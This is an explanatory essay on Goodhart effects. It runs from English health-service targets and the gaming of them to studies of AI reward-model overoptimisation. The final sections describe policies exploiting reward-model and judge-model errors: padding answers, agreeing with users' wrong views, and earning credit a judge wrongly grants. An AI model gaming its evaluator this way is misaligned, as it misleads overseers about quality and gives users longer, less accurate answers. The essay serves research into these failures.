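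Training can also increase the budget, because a more capable model gets more done with the same computation. In the square-root example with 80% of the drive from the score, a budget 1.44 times as large brings true value back to 1.41. But the unmeasured quality needs a budget 13 times as large to return to 0.71, and at that size the measured quality has reached about 3.5. Wang and Huang conjecture that this growth stops helping beyond some threshold, where a system gains more from producing work that is hard to evaluate than from doing better work. They have only a partial argument for this.

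A trial in India found that paying teachers bonuses for results in two subjects also raised results in subjects that earned no bonus. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, randomly assigned 300 rural government schools in Andhra Pradesh to bonuses for individual teachers, bonuses for whole schools, or no bonuses. The bonuses depended on pupils' gains in mathematics and language and averaged about 3% of a teacher's annual salary. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in the schools without bonuses. They also did significantly better in science and social studies, the unrewarded subjects, which teachers could have neglected because one teacher typically taught all subjects to a class.

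Muralidharan and Sundararaman had given two reasons why this might happen. First, teachers had plenty of effort to spare. An earlier national study found a quarter of them absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching. The teachers in the trial taught more, and more effectively, when they were present. Second, preparing for exams in these schools was probably not very different from good teaching. Both reasons fit the theory, since total effort grew and the tasks did not compete strongly for it. However, science is fairly close to the rewarded subjects, so the trial is weaker evidence about something like curiosity. In a Kenyan trial they cite, test scores rose but pupils did not keep the gains after the bonuses ended.

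How hard the system optimises also matters, especially if the score contains errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result for scores that equal true quality plus some error. An answer with a very high score is either very good or has a large error in its favour. If huge errors are rare compared with outstanding quality, choosing higher scores keeps finding better answers. If huge errors are more common, the top scores mostly reflect error and further optimisation stops helping. If they are more common still, further optimisation lowers true quality. A correlation between score and quality among ordinary answers therefore does not show that the highest scores are safe to pursue.

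*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that fully maximises a fixed proxy does disastrously unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. It also proves that even with very little information, some proxy and some amount of optimisation will improve on the starting point, which the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law". This result relies on a penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour, much like the drift penalty in RLHF. The proof gives no way to find the right amount of optimisation. Its starting point is also an uninformed system, such as an untrained network, which is easier to improve on than a good chatbot.

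### When a part can safely stand for the whole

A partial measure is safe to optimise if effort on the measured part helps the rest enough, or if something stops the measured part from taking resources that the rest needs. Suppose that in the square-root example, half of any effort spent on the measured quality also counts towards the unmeasured one, as when checking facts makes an answer more coherent. Putting all the effort into the measured quality then gives 1 for that quality and 0.71 for the other, and no other division of effort gives a total higher than this 1.71. Wang and Huang expect such a link to reduce the distortion but not remove it unless the link is perfect. In this example the link is imperfect, yet optimising only the measured quality does not lower the total.

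Another safeguard is to hold the omitted attributes constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the proxy weights its own attributes correctly and the machine cannot change the others, every gain in the proxy raises utility too. The wasteful website with 3 of each attribute could then raise revenue and engagement to 6.4 each while diversity and well-being stayed at 3. Its utility would be 18.8, compared with 14.1 under unrestricted optimisation. The site that starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7 already uses all its resources, so the same rule would prevent any improvement. The rule is also hard to apply when there are many omitted attributes and nobody has identified them.

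Designers can instead let the omitted attributes fall for a while and revise the proxy as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works for small steps if the proxy includes the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use, and if the machine never lowers an omitted attribute without using the resources this frees. When the four attributes are at 1, 1, 7 and 7, revenue and engagement add seven times as much utility per unit of resources as the other two, so they are the right ones to include in the proxy. Once all four reach 5, that advantage is gone and the designers need to stop. The machine must also move slowly enough for people to react. The most awkward requirement is that the designers must know how much every attribute is currently worth, including those they left out because they were hard to measure.

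Employers can also divide the job. Holmström and Milgrom show that, with two otherwise identical workers who put in different amounts of effort, it is best to give one the tasks that are easy to measure and the other the tasks that are hard to measure. The first worker can then have a strong bonus without neglecting anything, while the second has a weak one. A school could have one teacher for basic skills and another for thinking skills. It would be harder for a factory to separate using a machine from taking care of it.

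## What English health targets did to care that was not measured

Whether a target harms the work it leaves out depends on how much spare effort people have and whether the tasks compete for it. The English health targets are a good case for studying this because they applied to a whole country, while Scotland and Wales ran similar health services without star ratings, and economists have since analysed the records of millions of hospital visits.

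Bevan and Hood, who collected the official figures, call the improvements in English waiting times dramatic. In 2002, 23% of A&E patients in England stayed longer than four hours. Between April and June 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were using A&E. By March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list had officially waited more than 12 months for a planned admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

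England and Wales both set their ambulance services a target of reaching 75% of category A calls within eight minutes by 2001. Three English services managed this in 2000–01, and 26 out of 31 did in 2004–05. The Welsh service missed the target, and the Welsh government lowered it to 65% and then to 60%. According to Bevan and Hamblin, the service missed the lower targets too, although it spent more per head than rural services in England.

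English ambulance services were also supposed to reach 75% of less urgent calls within eight minutes, but the ratings ignored this standard. In every year from 2000–01 to 2004–05, only one service met it. The lowest share any service reached in time was 35% in 2000–01 and 27% in 2004–05. These calls therefore saw almost none of the improvement made on the calls that counted towards the ratings, though performance on them did not collapse.

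### Altered records

Some of the gains were false. The Commission for Health Improvement, the regulator that published the ratings, found that staff at one ambulance service had "corrected" response times from more than eight minutes to less than eight. A later analysis counted the calls at each response time for every ambulance service in England. Normally the count falls fairly smoothly as response times get longer. About a third of the services showed signs of correction, and one had a large spike at exactly eight minutes.

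To test the suspicious cases, the Commission fitted a line to the number of calls that took between seven and eight minutes, extended it by a minute, and compared the prediction with the number recorded between eight and nine. In most of the cases with a significant jump, the recorded number was outside the 95% prediction interval, so chance was an unlikely explanation. One service had a spike at every whole minute because of poor record-keeping, as its staff often rounded times to the nearest minute.

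These corrections explain only part of the improvement. Bevan and Hamblin report the Commission's estimate that the most dramatic corrections added at most 6% to a service's performance, while performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999. The effect of less visible tricks is much harder to measure. Each service decided which calls were category A, and the share ranged from under 10% of emergency calls to over 50%. Staff at many services alleged that control rooms put a call in category A only if an ambulance could get there in time, but the Commission found hard evidence of this just once.

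Getting caught did not always stop the practice. In 2006, after whistle-blowers at one ambulance service contacted the NHS counter-fraud service, an audit found that six of the 31 ambulance services had failed to record response times accurately. Wiltshire's service had been one of the worst offenders in the Commission's earlier investigation. Between April 2005 and July 2006, after at least two changes of leadership, its control room staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls.

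Some hospitals also altered their waiting lists. Bevan and Hood cite a 2001 National Audit Office report that found nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the adjustments came from junior staff following a bad procedure, and others looked deliberate. In 2002 the Audit Commission spot-checked 41 trusts and found errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three.

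The regulators also surveyed A&E patients, which provides a rough check on the official figures. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had. Patients can misremember how long they waited, so the 19-point gap does not measure cheating. There was a similar gap in 2002–03, when 139 of the 158 acute trusts officially dealt with 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they had been dealt with in that time. Still, the rise in the survey figure from 69% to 77% suggests that patients noticed some improvement too.

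### Accurate figures and worse care

The eye clinic that put off its follow-up visits did not need to alter any figures. Incident forms showed that 25 patients lost vision over two years because of the delays, and Bevan and Hood think the true number is probably higher. This is the clearest output distortion in the English record. The harm came to light because the hospital had recorded clinical incidents for all its patients. Another clinic could have delayed follow-up visits without recording incidents, and its published figures would have shown only shorter waits for new patients.

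Other distortions are less well documented. In a British Medical Association survey about A&E, doctors reported that hospitals were cancelling operations and drafting in extra staff while the government measured their performance. Ambulance services could give low priority to an urgent call from a family doctor, because such calls did not count as category A. There were also strong allegations that some services had moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more calls within eight minutes. A second target, for reaching 95% of category A calls within 14 or 19 minutes, put some limit on how long rural patients could wait.

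Publishing surgeons' death rates may have a similar effect. When only about 2% of patients die, one extra death can spoil a surgeon's figures for the year. Bevan and Hood mention anecdotal evidence that surgeons became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who often have the most to gain.

Like Hospital C with its assessment lounge, some hospitals met a target while defeating its purpose. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside A&E until they were confident of dealing with them within four hours, which stopped those ambulances from answering other calls. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for an emergency patient, and some responded by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

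Two more kinds of gaming depend on how the government sets the level of a target. In a threshold effect, organisations cluster around the required level, because those below it have to improve and those above it can get worse and still meet it. English ambulance services tried to reach their 75% target but not to exceed it. A ratchet effect occurs when managers expect this year's result to become next year's target, and so avoid doing too well. Bevan and Hood quote an old observation about Soviet factories that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent." Researchers had found ratchet effects in NHS cost targets in the 1990s. Hospital waiting times were probably less affected, because in 2000 the government announced the maximum waits for the next five years, so a hospital could not get an easier target by holding back.

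Nobody knows how common these practices were. Much of the data came from the organisations that the ratings judged, and the government never audited it systematically, so Bevan and Hood had to rely on inquiries, occasional inspections and anecdotes. The studies they cite found gaming at between 7% and 33% of organisations, but they covered different targets and different kinds of gaming, so the range is not an estimate for the health service as a whole. Bevan and Hood conclude that gaming was "far from trivial" and that nobody could say how much of the reported improvement it cancelled out. Working that out would require a comparison with what would have happened to patients without the targets, which a collection of bad cases cannot provide.

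### England compared with Scotland

Scotland provides one such comparison because, after 1999, it ran its own health service and neither published waiting times for each hospital nor tied them to managers' jobs. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compared the change in English waits with the change in Scottish waits over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally. Relative to Scotland, the number of people in England waiting 12 months or more fell by about 60%, and the number waiting over six months fell by about 20%.

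The improvement in waits was therefore largely real, but these data could not show what hospitals had given up to achieve it. The same economists investigated that in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008), using records of individual admissions from 1997 to 2004.

| Outcome | Change in England relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| Average wait for non-emergency treatment | 13 days shorter |
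| Wait that only the slowest tenth of patients exceeded | 55 days shorter |
| Non-emergency admissions | 11% more |
| Emergency admissions | No significant change |
| Average length of stay | No significant change |
| Deaths within 30 days, all admissions | 0.33 percentage points lower |
| Deaths within 30 days, heart attacks | 2.1 percentage points lower |
| Deaths within 30 days, emergency admissions | No significant change |

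English hospitals seem to have treated more patients without sending them home earlier or turning emergencies away. This resembles what happened in the Indian schools, where teachers were able to work harder and results also rose in the unrewarded subjects. Propper and colleagues suggest that NHS staff worked harder because they agreed that long waits were a problem, and that hospitals had time to reorganise because they knew the targets years ahead. The government was also spending more on health. The researchers still found a fall in waits after accounting for spending and staffing, but they think the extra money probably made reorganisation easier.

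Shorter waiting lists can hardly account for much of the fall in heart attack deaths, because people having heart attacks are treated as emergencies and never join a list. Something else probably changed in England but not in Scotland, and if it could lower deaths, it could also hide a small amount of harm caused by the targets.

A second comparison avoids this problem by using only hospitals in England. For each hospital and each quarter, Propper and colleagues calculated the share of the waiting list that would exceed the maximum wait unless the hospital treated those patients within three months. Hospitals where this share was higher admitted more patients, and their patients were no more likely to die, on several measures of mortality.

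Hospitals also took more people off their lists. For each extra percentage point of pressure, an average hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter, suspended 8 more and removed 14 more. Hospitals could suspend patients who were not medically ready or could not attend, and the time suspended did not count towards their wait. They could remove patients who had died or received treatment elsewhere. Both can be justified, but doing them more often when a deadline was close is suspicious. Propper and colleagues conclude that this was either better management of the lists or too rare to affect overall outcomes.

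They acknowledge that this conclusion is weak. Their death rates cover people whom hospitals treated, and some of the removed patients may never have received hospital treatment. Mortality is also a narrow measure of quality, since twenty-five people losing their sight at an eye clinic would not change it. So the best evidence that targets did little harm also depends on a synecdoche assumption, that deaths among treated patients can represent the quality of care.

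*You Don't Always Get What You Want*, an article from the health economics research organisation OHE, summarises a 2018 study of 161 English trusts by Elkomy and Cookson. Trusts with shorter average waits had more patients back in hospital within 28 days of discharge, which may mean that some trusts freed beds by sending people home too soon. But patients at trusts with shorter waits also reported larger improvements in their health. The article explains that some hospitals became more efficient while others cut corners, and a waiting-time target rewards both. The study found associations, so it does not prove that the targets caused either result.

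### The four-hour target

The A&E target attracted the most complaints about distortion. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, tested these complaints with data from all 155 hospital trusts in England that had an A&E. They looked for reduced effort on work that the target did not measure, and for gaming that made waits appear better than they were. Between 2003 and 2006 waits improved dramatically, and Kelman and Friedman found no evidence of any of the harmful effects that critics had predicted.

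This is hard to reconcile with patients waiting in ambulances outside hospitals. Perhaps such practices occurred but were too rare or too brief to affect national figures. Averages over 155 trusts are good for ruling out widespread harm but poor for detecting a few very bad hospitals.

However, the King's Fund, a health think tank, cites official figures published in 2009 showing that 66% of patients who left A&E in the last ten minutes before the four-hour deadline were admitted to a hospital ward, compared with 21% of all A&E patients. This may be because sicker patients take longer to assess and are also more likely to need a bed. Another possible explanation is that doctors admitted some patients just to meet the target.

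*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) separated the two explanations using records of A&E visits from April 2011 to March 2013. By then the required share was 95%, and hospitals that missed it risked losing money as well as reputation. In 2011–12 a hospital that missed the target in a given week was fined about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment it received for treating a patient.

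The economists had no records from before the target and no part of England without it, so they estimated its effect from how long patients stayed. Many stays ended right around four hours, producing a large spike in the data. The economists fitted a smooth curve to the stays well clear of the deadline, those under three hours or over 400 minutes, and used it to estimate how many patients would have left at each point in between if there had been no deadline. By this estimate, the target shortened affected patients' stays by 19 minutes, or 8%.

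The economists used a similar method for treatment and deaths. Some of the patients who left in the hour before the deadline would have left then anyway, and others left sooner because of the deadline. From the smooth curves, the economists worked out how many of these patients would normally go to a ward, or die within 30 days, and compared that with what happened.

The target distorted medical decisions. It raised a patient's chance of being admitted to a ward by 4.6 percentage points, to about an eighth above the expected rate. Doctors also ordered slightly more tests. The extra admissions brought no significant increase in procedures or in days spent in hospital, so many of them were probably made to meet the deadline. They still raised costs over 30 days by about 5%.

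Yet deaths within 30 days were 0.4 percentage points lower than expected, a fall of 14%. The effect shrank to about 3% after a year. In the published version of the paper, Gruber and colleagues (2023) again estimated a 14% fall in 30-day deaths, and estimated the time saved at 21 minutes.

Speed seems a more likely cause of this fall in deaths than the extra admissions. Among 36 groups of diagnoses, the target saved the most time for the most serious conditions. Deaths also fell most for those conditions, although their admissions rose no more than others'. When wards were crowded, the target caused fewer extra admissions but had much the same effect on deaths.

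A 14% fall in deaths is large for a 19-minute cut in waiting time, and the estimate rests on Gruber and colleagues' strong assumption that, among patients who would otherwise have overrun, doctors did not systematically choose which ones to hurry. If doctors tended to hurry the healthier ones, deaths among patients leaving before the deadline would look low even if the target had saved nobody. They checked this using age, sex and arrival by ambulance, and the only difference they found was a slightly higher share of women among the hurried patients. But these characteristics explain only about 6% of the variation in who dies, and doctors can see much more than that when they examine a patient. The finding that the target did not raise deaths among A&E patients seems more reliable than the exact size of the fall.

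The study also leaves out the rest of the hospital. It compares A&E patients with similar A&E patients and takes each hospital's staffing and equipment as given. If a hospital had moved nurses from its wards to A&E, as Hospital B did in the invented example, the harm to patients already on the wards would not appear in the results.

In 2009 New Zealand's government set a longer deadline than England's, asking hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. A University of Auckland briefing on the target treats it as established that similar targets in England had led to gaming, and describes research into how and why gaming varied between organisations and over time.

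The four-hour target still exists, but hospitals have long been missing it. In its 2025–26 planning guidance, NHS England asked them to meet it for 78% of patients by March 2026, below the formal standard of 95%. It also asked for 65% of patients to start planned treatment within 18 weeks, against a standard of 92%. If Gruber and colleagues are right about the value of speed, delays in A&E may now be doing more harm than the deadline did when hospitals were meeting it.

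### Paid and unpaid work in general practice

Family doctors' records allow a more direct test of neglect because they cover both rewarded and unrewarded tasks. In 2004 the government began to tie as much as a quarter of these doctors' income to a long list of indicators, such as whether they had measured the blood pressure of patients with certain conditions. *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) followed 42 kinds of care at 148 English practices with about 650,000 patients. The scheme paid for 23 kinds of care and not for the other 19.

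Care had been improving before the scheme started, so Doran and colleagues projected the 2000–01 to 2002–03 trends forwards and compared the projections with what the doctors did. In the first year of payments, 22 of the 23 paid activities were above the projection. Unpaid activities showed no overall change.

By the third year, fourteen paid activities were still above the projection, but six had fallen below it. Unpaid activities as a group were now significantly below the projection. Unpaid measurements, such as cholesterol tests for patients with high blood pressure, were 5.6% lower than projected, with seven of the nine kinds below projection. Unpaid prescribing had also fallen, though less consistently.

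Care that earned no incentive payments kept improving between the first and third years of the scheme, but more slowly than the earlier trend implied.

The projection is open to doubt. The scheme began everywhere at once, so Doran and colleagues had no practices outside it to compare with and could not check whether the old trends would have continued. Those trends might have slowed anyway, since improvement often does as the easier gains run out. The researchers did test their method on three years of data from before the scheme, using the first two to predict the third, and the predictions were close. The gains in paid care may also come partly from better recording. The four largest, all over 30%, were for noting whether patients smoked, and a doctor who had always asked about smoking could improve on that indicator just by writing the answer down.

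### What the stars revealed about other care

Even if targets did no harm to unmeasured care, a hospital's star rating might still be a poor guide to that care. Rowan, Harrison and colleagues (2004), in *Hospitals' star ratings and clinical outcomes*, tested this for adult critical care, one of the few areas with accurate data on patient outcomes. The Independent's *Highest-rated hospitals 'no safer for seriously ill'* reports that, among 102 hospitals, death rates in critical care were 4% lower at those with three stars than at those with none, but that the difference disappeared when the researchers allowed for how ill patients had been on arrival.

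This finding concerns the synecdoche assumption itself. It does not mean that chasing stars made critical care worse, since the two may have been largely unrelated. But a three-star hospital could contain a dreadful service and a zero-star hospital an excellent one. Bevan and Hood point out that some of the worst failures in the recent history of the NHS would not have lowered anyone's star rating, because the ratings did not count the kinds of death involved. These failures include the high death rate in children's heart surgery at Bristol in the 1990s and the family doctor Harold Shipman's murders of at least 215 patients.

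The hospital in Stafford, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, became the best-known example of such a failure. Between 2005 and 2009, staff there left patients in soiled bedclothes, put water out of their reach and failed to help people who could not feed themselves. Robert Francis, the barrister who chaired the public inquiry, reported in 2013 that the trust had concentrated on meeting national targets for access to care, balancing its budget and becoming a more independent foundation trust, rather than on providing acceptable care. Because the trust was under all three pressures, the case cannot show how much damage the targets would have done alone. The regulator had begun investigating in 2008 because death rates among the hospital's emergency patients looked unusually high. Such figures are poor measures of the quality of care, but here they were useful as a reason to investigate.

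## How models exploit the errors and omissions of automated scorers

AI researchers can save copies of a model at intervals during training, score each copy's answers with both the training evaluator and a better one, and see where the scores diverge. This gets them much closer to seeing what the training evaluator changed than anyone could get with targets in the English health service, because nobody could rerun the service without star ratings.

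### Too much optimisation against a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a policy's score from a reward model rises. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they replaced the raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models and tracked its scores from both those models and the gold model.

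They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was "best-of-n", in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. Either way, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is how far the chosen answers have moved from the policy's ordinary ones. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the gain wears off. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, the peak comes at a distance of 2.5, and by 5 the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with n up to 1,000,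 and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning is similar, with the logarithm of d in the brackets.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. The usual drift penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

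Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy producing kinds of answer that were absent from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers really are better in the comparisons used to train the reward model, it learns that longer is better, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues compare this to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the proxy leaves out attributes that people care about.

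The experiment covers only one of the two substitutions in human-feedback training. The small reward model served as a proxy for the gold model, whose scores could not be wrong because they defined quality. Real raters can be wrong, and Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also derived a limit on the improvement that a given amount of data can support. It is roughly proportional to

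√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow between the trained policy and the original. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation cannot raise the limit and may do harm. Under this formula, 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raise the limit by only about 40%. The peak scores in the experiment fitted a curve of this shape closely, although the "raters" were again a model.

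Developers can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, as judged by GPT-4's preferences, still rose and then fell, much as it does with a reward model. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

### What reward models misjudge

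Reward models have improved since 2022, but their errors still follow patterns that a policy could learn. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading a major public ranking.

One test for length bias gave five reward models a wrong answer to a school mathematics question alongside a correct one, and then alongside a wordier version of the same correct answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the wordier versions 477. The extra words should not change which answer wins. The oldest model did no better than chance on the ordinary answers but usually chose the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models, by contrast, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

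The reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average. When the answer was wrong, all five scored the version without the hedge higher, even though it was more misleading. Hosking and colleagues found a similar distrust of cautious text among crowdworkers, so reward models may have learned this bias from people.

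Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement with the user. They kept only questions that a reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt that contained a user's mistaken view. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

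Fein and colleagues partly fixed some of these errors. A reward model represents an answer as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space. They found the direction in that space that separated, for example, hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted it. This reduced the biases about length and doubt, and in some models a bias about the order of answers, with little loss of general accuracy. It did not work for agreement, because making the reward models less favourable to wrong suggestions also made them less favourable to right ones or made them worse in some other way. Their tests mostly used questions with known answers, and they did not check which of these biases a policy would learn in training.

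In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that correcting one bias can make another worse. They trained a small language model with one of the five reward models, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep answers short. Training without the penalty did not change the model's accuracy or expressed confidence. With the penalty, its answers got shorter, as intended, but it became overconfident and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have thought the correction had worked.

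Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases in reward models and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than just moved it. Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but the model trained on its scores will write different answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking those new answers for several faults at once.

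### Wrong credit from a judge model

Because a judge model gives a separate verdict on each criterion, Mahmoud and colleagues could measure how much of a model's improvement came from wrong verdicts. In their set-up, the reward for an answer is

R = [Σ₊ w × g + Σ₋ |w| × (1 − g)] / Σ |w|

where w is a criterion's weight and g is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The first sum covers desirable criteria, which have positive weights, and the second covers undesirable ones, which have negative weights. Suppose a rubric gives 5 for the right diagnosis, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and −2 for recommending a needless drug. An answer with the right diagnosis, no advice about doctors and no needless drug scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. All the weights in their training data happened to be positive, so the reward was just the share of the total weight that the judge credited.

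The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues trained it separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, using one of two judges in each run. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models from different companies marked the same answers again: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

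Even before training, 10.3% of the weak judge's verdicts in medicine and 19.8% in science credited criteria that most of the panel rejected, compared with about 5% for the strong judge in both subjects. Training could make such mistakes more common by favouring the answers that caused them.

To track exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy's answers every 25 training steps. They took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected, which they call the exploitation rate. If the judge starts crediting ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40%.

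| Judge used in training | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the new credit was wrong by the panel's standard. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed almost the same rise in medicine, so the problem was not limited to small models.

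The exploitation rate is a share of new credit, so it could rise without the policy finding any new way to exploit the judge. A noisy judge will change a few verdicts at random, and once real improvement stops, these changes make up more of the new credit. But other results also point to a problem. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the weak judge's own score kept climbing. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the same policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

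Both scores under the weak judge still ended higher than they started. If these rubrics measure quality well, training with the weak judge was worthwhile, and the developers' mistake would be training for too long.

The strong judge's errors are less certain. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did (around 80 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement), so some of the 15–28% of new credit that the panel rejected may have been deserved. Mahmoud and colleagues think the true rates are, if anything, higher, because they counted a credit as wrong only when all three panel members rejected it.

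### Three kinds of wrong credit

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 53,000 wrongly awarded credits by the reason for the mistake. The credits fell into three groups of similar size.

In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the judge gave credit when only some were met. For example, if an answer has to explain at least three symptoms, a judge might give credit for listing three without explanations.

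In another 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't say. For example, an answer might recommend a blood test without giving the reason that the criterion requires. A judge that can fill in the reason itself can easily credit the answer as if it had stated it.

In the remaining 29.4%, the answer was on the right subject but did not make the required claim. One criterion in the data requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A judge making this mistake might accept an answer that says only that pregnancy affects the blood.

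The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the different kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. This suggests the mistakes come from the difficulty of checking rubrics rather than from one model's peculiarities. If so, a better judge would make fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds.

In one of *MetaRubric*'s tests, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, without asking where the patient lives or giving a schedule, but the judge credits the answer anyway.

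To find out how much such verdicts depend on what an answer contains, the researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training and had another model delete whatever the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the researchers instead deleted only generic statements and kept the required content, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. Including the required content therefore raised the rate by only 11 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 25 for GPT-5.4-mini. The deleting model may sometimes have left traces of that content, but probably not often enough to explain such high rates of credit. In training with either judge, the reward rose while the scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell.

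### A warning sign that needs no judge

Using three leading models to mark every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to tell when training had stopped helping. Their measure, the self-internalization gap, starts with answers the policy writes while it can see the rubric. It compares how likely the policy is to write those answers when given the rubric and when given only the user's question. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to answer as if it could see the rubric.

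This works because the policy is good at following a rubric it can see. Even before training, its medical answers scored 0.75 with the panel when the policy could see the rubric and 0.25 when it could not. Training with the weak judge never raised the ordinary answers above 0.38.

Within each training run, the gap tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing at about the time the panel's score peaked, while the judge's own score showed no sign that training should stop. But the gap measures progress towards answers that fit the rubric, so it can't be used to detect what the rubric leaves out. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, and the answers had a different problem.

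### Faults that the rubric did not penalise

When the panel models used the rubric, they usually preferred the policy trained on medical prompts with the strong judge to the original model, but they did not when they judged without the rubric. In that case, they also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality, judged without the rubric | Original model | Trained model | Change |
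|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. In all four training runs, judges without the rubric rated the trained model below the original overall. When the strong judge did the marking, the decline was about half as large in medicine and about a fifth as large in science.

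Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. About nine-tenths of the weight was on criteria for including something, and a model can earn most of that weight by writing more. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. By weight, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the largest gain in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor. The share of criteria met for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

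Longer answers also contained more false claims, but meeting more of the inclusion criteria barely correlated with the proportion of false claims. The model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. That is still bad for a patient, who could act on more false claims and has to read nearly three times as much to find the useful information.

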